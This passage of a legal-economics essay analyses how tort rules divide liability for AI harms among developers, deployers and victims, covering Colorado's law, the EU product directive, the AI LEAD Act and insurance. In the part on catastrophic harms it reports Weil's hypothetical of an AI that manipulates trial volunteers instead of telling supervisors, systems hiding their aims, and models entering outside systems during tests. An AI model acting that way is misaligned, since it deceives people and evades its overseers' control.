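The court must divide fault between the two companies "based on their relative fault for the violation". The statute does not define relative fault, so the developer's incentive depends on how courts interpret it. American discrimination law can make a company liable for a practice that excludes a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the exclusion. The rule works like negligence if courts give no share to a developer that tested its tool properly, and like shared strict liability if they give it a share merely for supplying the tool. In the database example,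 that difference raised the break-even share from 29% to 50%.

The act creates no new joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so any that Colorado courts already allowed in discrimination cases remains. Goodwin describes the law as ruling out joint and several liability, which is broader than the text. The act also does not reduce a victim's award for the victim's own fault unless existing law already does.

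The law also voids indemnity clauses that make a developer or deployer cover damages resulting from the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. Without this ban, a developer with enough bargaining power could make the deployer cover the developer's share of damages, and the jury's percentages would no longer affect the developer's spending on testing. Under one exception, a developer that has supplied the documentation the law requires can still make the deployer cover claims over uses the developer never intended. Companies can also insure themselves.

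The act replaced Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the earlier law would have required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, a risk-management program, and yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems. The new law drops all of these but keeps duties to document the software, notify people affected by it, and offer human review of adverse decisions where commercially reasonable.

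The old kind of duty has an economic advantage because it does not shrink when more companies share the blame. A company that expects 10% of the fault has to carry out the same assessment as one that expects 90%. But companies must do the paperwork even where it prevents little harm. Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing their systems voluntarily so that they can show they took reasonable care. That is plausible for a company that expects to bear half the fault in a lawsuit, but less so for one that expects to bear a fifth.

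Public enforcement is unlikely to fill the gap. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation and notice duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this plan is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least a year after the final rules appear.

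A lawsuit might also interfere. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold because the AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law. But in late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the date the new obligations begin.

### How a developer might draft "intended use"

In Colorado discrimination cases, the provision that matters most to developers makes them liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Under ordinary tort law, a court would usually ask whether the developer should have foreseen the use. Under the Colorado provision, a developer could know that many employers misuse its product in the same way and still owe nothing, provided it had never encouraged them.

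Developers therefore have reason to describe their products narrowly. The simplest approach is to forbid their use in employment decisions altogether. That will not protect a developer whose salespeople demonstrate the product by ranking job applicants, because the statute's six verbs are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. A developer's lawyers would have to check the advertising, manuals and default settings as well as the contract. This rule is sensible because a company that earns money from a use should not be able to disclaim it in a contract.

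A subtler clause would allow employers to use the tool only with a trained reviewer who reads every application, but many employers will buy such a tool to avoid that work. When an employer lets the tool reject people automatically, the developer will argue that this was not the intended manner of use. The argument should fail if the developer built an automatic-rejection setting, because it "configured" the product for that. The argument is much stronger if the employer connected the tool to its own system.

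The most ambitious clause would permit only "lawful and non-discriminatory" decisions. Every discriminatory decision would then count as an unintended use, and the developer could never be liable. Courts would probably reject this reading because it would make the provision on developers' liability pointless.

The act also has exemptions that help developers of general-purpose AI. It does not cover chatbots that give consumers information if nobody markets or intends them for these decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids using them that way. A company that makes a component, such as an underlying model, does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. This second exemption gives model companies a reason not to study how their business customers use their models, since they may lose the protection if they learn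 of such a use.

A narrow definition can weaken a developer's incentive to spend on safety, as the database example shows. Suppose a rule like Colorado's applied to data losses, and the developer's documents allowed companies to use the agent only behind a confirmation screen. When a deployer leaves out the screen, the developer's expected damages fall from $1.155 million to zero. The rule then works like contributory negligence, with the deployer in the place of the careless victim. If deployers holding more than 60% of the data leave out the screen, the developer saves money by skipping the training. Under ordinary negligence with a 33% share, it would buy the training no matter how many deployers were careless.

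The rule does give deployers a strong reason to follow the documentation, because they lose the developer as a co-defendant if they stray from it. Careful deployers will also want contracts that list their planned uses, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon advise. The act helps them by requiring developers to disclose known limitations and known harmful uses. But developers are released from liability for unintended uses even if they haven't made those disclosures. Making the release conditional on disclosure would have given developers a stronger reason to warn deployers, without burdening honest developers.

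### Defect as the dividing line

In product suits, the developer's share of responsibility usually depends on what counts as a defect. Most American courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, while under European law a product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If courts find defects readily, the developer pays for most accidents, much as it would under strict liability. If victims can seldom prove a defect, the losses stay with them or fall on users and deployers.

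A good definition of fault would consider who could control the risk and who knew about it. Car owners, for example, should be responsible for replacing worn tires because that is cheaper than inventing tires that never wear out. Makers should pay for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented cheaply. Fault is harder to divide for AI because the user of an autonomous agent controls much less than the driver of an ordinary car, and the developer cannot foresee everything the agent will do.

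Developers can shift blame to deployers and users by requiring more human supervision than is worthwhile. A company that tells radiologists to recheck every scan its system reads moves some of the blame to them at almost no cost to itself, while the hospital loses most of the time it hoped to save. Courts could apply the Hand formula to such instructions, comparing the cost of following them with the expected harm they prevent. A deployer would then not be negligent for leaving out a confirmation screen that costs more than the harm it prevents, even if the manual requires one.

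### Strict liability or fault for developers

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues for strict liability for developers and a fault standard for deployers. His examples include a doctor who uses AI to read scans and a semi-autonomous car that hits a cyclist. The patient may not know that AI is involved, and the cyclist knows nothing about the car. Since neither victim can do much to avoid the harm, Herbosch wants both to have claims against the developer and the deployer.

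Herbosch makes two exceptions to strict liability for developers. The first covers harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, such as a doctor's reliance on a simple tool whose limits the developer has explained. The second covers systems with large benefits to third parties, such as cars that reduce accidents for everyone. For these systems, he would spread part of the cost across society through subsidies or compulsory insurance, since a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit may build too little.

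Herbosch would raise deployers' duty of care as they learn more about the system, which gives developers a reason to disclose what they know. This rule could also let developers substitute documentation for safety measures. If a thorough manual cut the developer's strict-liability share in the database example from 60% to 33%, training would save the developer $0.66 million instead of $1.2 million, and the developer would stop buying it. The manual might still be worth having if it led the deployer to add the screen, but the screen would prevent only half as much harm as the training. Herbosch himself warns against encouraging developers to emphasize deployers' negligence when the developers could reduce the harm.

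Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. He argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover a technology with so many uses and that it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. It also applies when a company only stores a model or runs it internally, which product law may not cover. The 33% example gives his position some support, as long as courts also hold careless developers liable for accidents that training would not have prevented.

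Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more negligence claims for economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a victim could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate safety expectations. An agent that deletes a company's records without permission might qualify. The doctrine would move negligence somewhat closer to strict liability, since developers would face juries in cases that a judge would now dismiss for lack of evidence. He still worries, as he did in his 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, that tort law discourages developers from investigating risks, and he thinks regulation before release is urgently needed.

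Other scholars would choose the rule by type of use. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, recommend negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favors liability without fault for some physical harms, partly because health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, which leaves consumers little financial reason to demand safer ones. Varying the rule by use suits the dilution problem, because the danger of underinvestment in safety is greatest where many companies and users share the blame. The drawback is uncertainty about which rule applies, especially for a model that can read a scan, operate a browser and write a contract.

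### The case against wider developer liability

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, doubts that tort law is a good way to govern AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that software has driven American growth partly because developers have been largely free of tort liability. He expects judges to expand that liability once they start applying it to AI, as they did with product liability in the twentieth century. Fathom, an organization where Ball is a fellow, adds that lay juries would judge a developer's precautions years later, after the field had changed completely.

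For most harms, Ball would prefer that AI systems negotiate contracts case by case, with participating companies shielded from tort suits. A florist might get generous protection from its AI supplier and a hospital much less. This could work well between a developer and a deployer, who can compare the cost of precautions and agree on who should take them. It would do much less for the electronics store owner, who had no contract with anyone who ran the agent. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but if the shield also blocks their lawsuits, the companies have little reason to offer much unless a legislature sets a minimum. Lawfare notes that under current law, a company's duty of reasonable care does not come from a contract.

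Ball also proposes a compromise that is closer to existing law. Companies or a standards body would set best practices, and a developer that followed them would be safe from liability. A developer could instead ignore them and rely on its insurance. Ball counts this option as an advantage because a startup may have found a better method. The option is harmless if the developer would have to pay for the whole loss. But in the database example, a developer that expects to be assigned only 20% of the fault would save $0.3 million a year by ignoring a standard that required the training, even if it had no better method.

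## When a party cannot pay its share

If a court orders a company with $30 million in assets and no insurance to pay a victim $100 million, the victim can collect at most $30 million. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* when its assets and insurance fall short of the damages. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the shortfall also changes how a company behaves before an accident, because the company ignores losses it will never have to pay.

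### A developer with too little to lose

In the database example, suppose the deployer and the customers take their precautions, while the developer has $30 million in assets and no insurance. Without the $1.0 million training, the yearly chance of losing the $100 million of data is 2.5%. The developer can lose only $30 million, whatever the court awards, so it expects to pay $0.75 million a year. That is less than the training costs, so it skips the training. The training would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $40 million to lose.

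Under strict liability, the developer needs more than $50 million, because even a careful developer must pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell proved more generally that a company with modest assets is more likely to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. As with shared fault, that advantage disappears if courts excuse a careless developer from accidents that the training would not have prevented.

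Doubts about causation raise the amount the developer needs to have at stake. If those doubts lead judges to release it from liability in a quarter of cases, it needs about $53 million at stake under the ordinary negligence rule.

A developer short of assets also has too little reason to limit how widely it releases the agent. Once a possible loss exceeds $30 million, a bigger loss costs the developer nothing more, so it can license the agent to a host with $1 billion of data as readily as to one with $100 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

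The developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full coverage for the untrained agent would cost at least $2.5 million a year, and 70% of that premium would cover losses that the developer's customers would otherwise bear.

The largest AI companies could easily pay a $100 million judgment, and only a much larger one would exhaust their assets. But many of the companies that build products on their models are startups, and the damages from one bad accident could exceed everything they own.

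### A careless deployer with no money

Suppose the developer can pay any judgment and the deployer is a startup with no assets. The startup leaves out the $0.4 million confirmation screen because it has nothing to lose in court. If the developer also skips its training, the yearly chance of an accident is 3.5%. The table shows what the developer then expects to pay, depending on the share of fault a jury gives it.

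| Developer's share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | $1.155m | $3.5m |
| 20% | $0.70m | $3.5m |
| 10% | $0.35m | $3.5m |

At 33% the developer buys the $1.0 million training under either rule, though only narrowly under several liability. At 20% or 10% it buys the training only under joint and several liability. If courts count only the accidents that the training would have prevented, the figures at 33% fall to $0.66 million under several liability and $2.0 million under joint and several liability, so the developer again buys the training only under the latter. Joint and several liability therefore solves the problem of a developer whose share is too small to make it careful. Nguyen and colleagues, the jury researchers, favor the rule for AI cases, but Colorado chose not to extend it in its new law on automated decisions. The rule also helps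 victims. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* points out that several liability leaves the victim to find and sue every wrongdoer in the hope that the payments add up to the whole loss.

Under negligence, joint and several liability makes companies police their business partners less than people often say. A developer that has trained its model owes nothing under either rule, so it no longer has a financial reason to care whether the startup adds the confirmation screen, even though the screen is worth its cost. The developer will police the startup only if a court would call it careless to supply a company without checking for the screen.

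Strict liability gives the developer a much stronger incentive to make sure the startup has a screen. A developer that has trained its model pays $1.5 million a year if the startup has no screen and $0.5 million if it has one, so it would gain by paying for the screen itself, building it into the agent, or refusing to supply anyone who removes it.

This works only if the developer can influence its customers. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* reports that economists generally favor joint and several liability where one party can monitor the others, as a principal contractor can with its subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how deployers use it and cut them off, but one that has published its model for anyone to download cannot.

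The main drawback of joint and several liability comes from courts' mistakes. Suppose the developer trains its model, the startup still has no screen, and in half of the remaining accidents a jury wrongly assigns the developer 10% of the fault. The developer expects to pay $0.075 million a year for these mistakes under several liability and $0.75 million under joint and several liability. Under joint and several liability, it will therefore spend an extra $0.4 million on the wasteful $1.4 million training program if that would protect it from these mistakes. If nothing would protect it and the startup's business brings in only $0.5 million a year, it will stop supplying the startup. That is a good outcome if the agent is not worth the risk when a startup is this careless. But a developer that cannot tell careful startups from careless ones may turn both away, or charge both a higher price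 that only the careless ones should pay.

Joint and several liability can also reduce safety spending when the developer itself is short of money. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe a "domino" effect in which one company's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too. Suppose that liability is strict, the developer has $30 million and a 33% share, and the startup has nothing. For $0.5 million a year, the developer could make the agent delete data only in small batches, which would cut the loss from an accident from $100 million to $40 million. Under several liability, this would reduce the developer's payment from $30 million to $13.2 million. At a 3.5% annual chance of an accident, that saves $0.59 million a year, so the developer takes the precaution. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe more than it has with or without the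 precaution. It would therefore save nothing by taking the precaution and would not do so, even though the precaution would reduce expected harm to customers by $2.1 million a year.

Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither joint and several liability nor several-only liability is always better when companies may run out of money. For AI, joint and several liability works best when the developer is rich and can control how others use its model.

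### Who bears a share that nobody can collect

Some states take a middle course, which the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, also recommends. If one party cannot pay, the court divides the unpaid share among all the others in proportion to their fault, including a victim who was at fault. In the $100,000 server accident, the jury gave the store owner 10% of the fault, the developer 20%, the deployer 30% and the restaurant owner 40%. If the restaurant owner cannot pay any of his $40,000, the store owner bears about $6,667 of it, the developer about $13,333 and the deployer $20,000.

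| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Store owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Reallocation | $33,333 | $50,000 | $16,667 |
| Joint and several liability, after contribution | $36,000 | $54,000 | $10,000 |

Reallocation gives the developer nearly as much reason to be careful as joint and several liability does. The gap widens if the deployer cannot pay either, with the developer owing $66,667 under reallocation and $90,000 under joint and several liability. Reallocation also gives victims a little more reason to take care, since a victim who was partly at fault bears part of the unpaid share.

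Reallocation leaves a victim who is not at fault in the same position as joint and several liability would. In the database example with careful customers and a penniless startup, both rules move the startup's whole share to the developer.

### What happened when states abandoned the old rule

Most American states restricted joint and several liability in the 1980s and 1990s, typically by adopting the modified form with a threshold of about half the fault. Two studies by overlapping teams found that accidents decreased afterward. If the old rule had made rich defendants careful, accidents should have increased.

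Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied American births from 1989 to 2001. They compared births in the same county before and after its state changed its law, allowing each state its own trend. Courts in Illinois and Ohio struck down reforms, so some laws also changed in reverse, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a general trend. After a state restricted joint and several liability, Caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications of labor by 13%. Complications that no doctor could have prevented, such as breech birth, did not change, and neither did newborns' health scores. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a careless doctor might owe, had the opposite effect, raising preventable complications by 6%.

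Their explanation is that doctors did not bear the full cost of their mistakes under the old rule, because a patient could collect everything from the hospital, the party with the most money. The reform tied doctors' liability more closely to their own errors. A later study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 also found fewer preventable complications after the reform, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*.

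Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied accidental deaths in every state from 1981 to 2004. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. The remaining deaths were mostly from falls, drownings, suffocations and fires. Restricting joint and several liability cut these deaths by 2.8% to 3.4%, which would be 1,433 to 1,738 fewer deaths a year if every state had done it. The effect grew to 4.6% for reforms more than five years old. Deaths did not start falling in the two years before a reform, which is evidence that the drop was not just part of an existing trend. They found no effect on deaths from car crashes or overdoses.

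*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) examined much the same question but found no significant effect of this reform, according to Carvell and colleagues. They attribute the difference mainly to the treatment of overdoses and state trends. Estimates that depend on such choices deserve some caution.

In the model that Carvell and colleagues built to interpret their findings, joint and several liability makes the rich defendant take too much care and the others too little, so restricting the rule makes the rich defendant take less care and the others more. Whether accidents then rise or fall depends on whose care does more to prevent them. They add that a rich defendant who owes only its own share of the damages has reason to bring the other wrongdoers into court to prove their share of the fault, which may frighten even people with no money.

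The studies are good evidence that joint and several liability can make AI deployers complacent if they can afford damages but expect a richer developer to pay. A hospital chain that runs a diagnostic model is in roughly the same position as the doctors. The studies are much weaker evidence that developers would remain careful under several liability, because they counted accidents, not the richest defendant's precautions. In the database example, the developer's training prevents twice as much harm as the deployer's screen. A reform that led the deployer to add the screen, but left the developer with a 20% share and no reason to do the training, would make accidents more likely.

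Currie and MacLeod note that malpractice insurance covers nearly all of the damages doctors owe, and that doctors worry more about their reputation and the ordeal of being sued than about paying damages. A software startup with no assets and a short history may not worry much about its reputation or about being sued.

### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability for defective products with joint and several liability. It covers products released after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive treats an AI developer as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*). A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also liable without fault (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

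If several of these companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect all of it from any of them. The company that pays can then seek repayment from the others under national law. The directive's one exception lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product waive this right against that firm by contract. This makes it easier for a small model developer to find customers, but it weakens the developer's reason to invest in safety, since victims will usually sue the better-known company that sold the finished product.

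The directive also largely prevents the developer from escaping liability by blaming someone else. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. This applies when a hacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, and when a business uses the agent carelessly, though national law may let the developer reclaim money from that business. A court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the victim's own fault, and the directive sets no threshold for this. The developer cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.

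Developers keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes it. But they remain responsible for what they do after the sale. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can make the maker liable for as long as it controls the software.

For the harms the directive covers, this is close to the strict version of joint and several liability that made the developer in the example pay for a startup's confirmation screen. But the directive would not cover the database accident. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The electronics store owner could not claim for his order records either, although a family whose photographs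 the same agent deleted could. Lost money on its own does not count. The directive therefore gives developers of medical, household and companionship products a considerable extra incentive to spend on safety, but adds little for developers of business software.

The directive partly addresses defendants who are absent or cannot pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, and in some cases a distributor or online marketplace. If the liable companies are insolvent, countries may set up schemes to compensate victims, preferably without public money. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance, so a small European developer with few assets still has only a weak incentive to spend on safety.

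Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and Januschewsky reported that Austria still had no government bill five days before the deadline. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president were divided in October over reviving such rules.

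### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) takes a different approach to developers who cannot pay. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee the same day. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

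The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, including strict liability for systems in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition. Unlike the European directive, it would cover financial losses. A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to release any deployer that did neither and asks to leave the case.

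If the developer is missing from the lawsuit because it is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may also owe whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can try to recover that money, but its right to do so is worth little against an insolvent developer.

This gives deployers a reason to choose developers carefully. Suppose a deployer has added its confirmation screen and is considering an untrained model from a developer with no assets. The deployer would have to pay the developer's expected damages of $2.5 million a year, so it would rather pay $1.0 million extra for a trained model or buy from a developer that can pay its own damages. Deployers are better able than accident victims to check a developer's finances, and can do so before an accident.

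The wording leaves a gap, because the deployer is liable in the developer's place only when the developer "is not a party" to the lawsuit. A developer with $30 million might appear in court, lose and leave $70 million unpaid. The bill prevents the judge from releasing the deployer in that case, but it does not clearly make the deployer pay the rest. Victims' lawyers might respond by not suing the developer, even though the bill is meant to hold developers responsible.

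The clause on shared fault is also hard to interpret. If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but liability for only one's own portion is normally called several liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' summary, says simply that the two may be jointly and severally liable. If a developer bears 33% of the fault for a $100 million accident and the deployer has no money, the developer could owe $33 million under one reading and $100 million under the other.

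The bill would also ban contract terms between developers and deployers that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm the system causes. The same ban would cover the terms and conditions that users accept, and courts could not enforce terms that violate it. Without this protection, a developer could make itself effectively judgment-proof by capping its liability at a few months' subscription fees. The word "unreasonably" still leaves room for some caps, though, and large deployers with good lawyers may accept them in exchange for lower prices.

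### Requiring insurance or assets

Legislatures could instead require developers to show in advance that they can pay. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares two ways to do this, a minimum level of assets and compulsory insurance. In one example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the person must buy $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000, closer to the expected harm.

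Suppose the law required the developer with $30 million to insure against the full $100 million loss under strict liability. If the insurer can check whether the developer has trained its model, a fair premium is $0.5 million with the training and $2.5 million without it. The developer buys the training because its total cost is then $1.5 million instead of $2.5 million.

If the insurer cannot check whether the developer has bought the training, the premium is the same either way and the developer skips it. Insurers foresee this and charge everyone $2.5 million. Full coverage can then be worse than none. Without insurance, a developer with $60 million at stake would have bought the training because it would have saved $1.2 million a year, but it has no reason to once a policy covers every loss. Shavell (1986) notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because officials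 feared it would make people careless.

An AI insurer could check some precautions fairly cheaply. For example, it could run an agent on a dummy database and count how often the agent deletes records without asking. It would be harder for the insurer to judge whether engineers took troubling test results seriously before a launch. Compulsory insurance therefore suits dangers that can be tested well. Where tests are poor, insurers should leave the developer to bear part of each loss.

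A minimum asset rule does not weaken anyone's incentives, but it shuts out small companies, including some whose operation would be worthwhile. Shavell proved that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. In the example, a minimum just above $50 million would be enough to make every permitted developer train its model under strict liability. But suppose a developer with $30 million has an agent worth $5.0 million a year to its users. Even without training, the expected harm and the cost of other parties' precautions total only $3.0 million a year, so banning the agent would waste $2.0 million a year. Compulsory insurance would let that developer operate and, if the insurer can check its training, would also make it safer.

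Shavell also considers making parent companies or shareholders liable, regulating safety directly and punishing some conduct as a crime. Direct regulation works even on a company with no assets, but only for precautions that the regulator knows about. Another option is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault, which Haykel (2025) describes as a safety net in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. It pays victims quickly, but it gives developers a reason to be careful only if riskier ones have to pay more into it.

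### Harms too large for any company to pay

An AI system that helped someone kill a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and the courts might not be working well enough to hear the claims. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens.

Weil proposes that courts treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger, and hold developers strictly liable for the harm. He argues that negligence is too narrow a test, because a court would ask whether a developer did the standard tests and not whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood system at all. He also proposes that courts award *punitive damages*, an extra sum on top of the victim's loss, after a "near miss",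 meaning an accident that caused modest harm but could easily have been a catastrophe. The extra sum would reflect the risk the developer had created of harm too large for it to pay for.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and struggles to find volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer may be able to pay for the patients' injuries, but they are evidence that the system deceives people to reach its goals. A more cunning system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

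Suppose a model has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $10 million a year. If courts can collect at most $1 billion from its developer, and only after the catastrophe, the developer expects to pay $0.1 million a year. Punitive damages for near misses can close this gap if near misses are common enough. If they are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, with a 10% yearly chance, punitive damages of $100 million for each one would make the developer expect to pay the full $10 million. If they are only ten times as common, each award would have to be $10 billion. Courts could collect only a tenth of that, so the developer would expect to pay about $1 million. Weil accepts this limit, saying that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss when near misses are 1,000 times as common, but are unlikely to work for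 the most extreme risks when near misses are only ten times as common.

Nobody knows which ratio is right for AI. Several times within months in 2026, models entered outside systems during tests, and these incidents look like the near misses Weil has in mind. An extra award would also give the victims, most of whom lost little, a reason to sue. But those incidents mainly reveal the risk from systems that misbehave openly. As Weil's example suggests, a system that hides its aims until it can do serious damage would produce few warnings.

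Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. In the example above, a judge who put that chance at 0.1% instead of 0.01% would award ten times too much. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better ways of measuring such risks. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The awards Weil proposes would often exceed that ratio because they punish a large risk after a small harm. A statute could change the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit.

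Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train its model to avoid the visible, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the underlying flaw in place. There would then be fewer warnings before a catastrophe.

Other companies may object that these measures would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue. That is persuasive when customers receive most of the benefits, but less so when a system also helps people who never pay for it. In that case, Herbosch would spread some of the cost across society. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They could still be sued where their products hurt people, but those judgments may be hard to enforce against a company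 with no assets there.

In a 2024 letter about a California AI safety bill, Anthropic favored holding developers responsible when a catastrophe happens and their safety plan fell short of best practice. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough for an unsolved technical problem, and that victims cannot collect afterward if the company is bankrupt or the legal system has collapsed. In the American approach to nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear plants and makes it easier for victims to collect, while regulators enforce detailed safety rules. Weil rejects this approach for AI because he thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is compensation, and that regulators do not yet know how to write rules that would make advanced AI safe.

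The database example supports Weil's objection to caps. If a law limited the developer's liability to $30 million for each accident, even a developer with billions would behave like one with $30 million and skip the training. A cap can work if regulators require the training directly, but then the safety comes from the regulation. Weil himself would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs, if warnings turn out to be rare.

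## How contracts and prices move the loss again

Companies often cap their liability for accidents in their contracts. They also use indemnity clauses, in which one company agrees to pay another's liabilities, and raise prices when they expect to pay damages. A jury's division of fault therefore determines what each company owes the victim, but not who ultimately bears the cost.

### Bargaining around the court's division

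Suppose again that the deployer and the customers in the database example take their precautions, so that only the developer's $1.0 million training is in doubt. If the law makes the developer pay for every accident, it buys the training, which cuts its expected damages from $2.5 million a year to $0.5 million. If the law makes the deployer pay instead, the deployer saves $2.0 million a year by using a trained model, so it will pay up to that much extra for one. Since the training costs the developer only $1.0 million, they agree on an extra charge between those amounts, and the developer trains the model under either rule.

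Economists trace this argument to Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will reach the efficient outcome whichever of them the law holds responsible. The same logic applies to an indemnity clause. If the deployer has promised to repay the developer's damages, the deployer bears the loss and has the same reason to pay for a trained model.

The bargain works only if the deployer has money to lose and can tell a trained model from an untrained one before paying. If it cannot tell them apart, the developer could charge the extra price and skip the training. The deployer will foresee this and refuse to pay extra, so the developer will not train the model, and the social cost will be $3.0 million a year instead of $2.0 million.

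The electronics store owner in the server accident was not a party to any such bargain. A contract between the developer and the deployer cannot reduce what he may claim from either, so if he can collect his whole loss from one of them, the two companies together still have reason to prevent it. But some of the loss may stay with him, perhaps because he was 1% at fault in a contributory negligence state or because the company that owes him is judgment-proof. Neither company bears that part of the loss, so the price they negotiate for the model does not reflect it.

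### What model providers promise their customers

Model providers' standard terms move most losses toward the companies that build on their models. The main exception is intellectual property. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a paying business customer against a claim that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and will pay the judgment. It makes no such promise about other kinds of harm. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar indemnity.

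| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pays third-party claims over | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer pays third-party claims over | Data it supplied, prohibited uses | Its own applications and content, use in breach of the agreement |
| Cap on most other liability between them | Fees from the past 12 months | Payments from the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
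| Losses neither can recover, with some exceptions | Lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses | Lost profits and other indirect losses |

The cap does not limit the indemnities, which matters most for the customer's indemnity to the developer. If a deployer built the database agent on a model under OpenAI's terms, and the owners of the lost data sued OpenAI, the deployer would have to repay whatever OpenAI paid them. Anthropic's customer indemnity is narrower, although a lawyer might argue that it covers a claim over deleted records because the claim concerns data the customer supplied.

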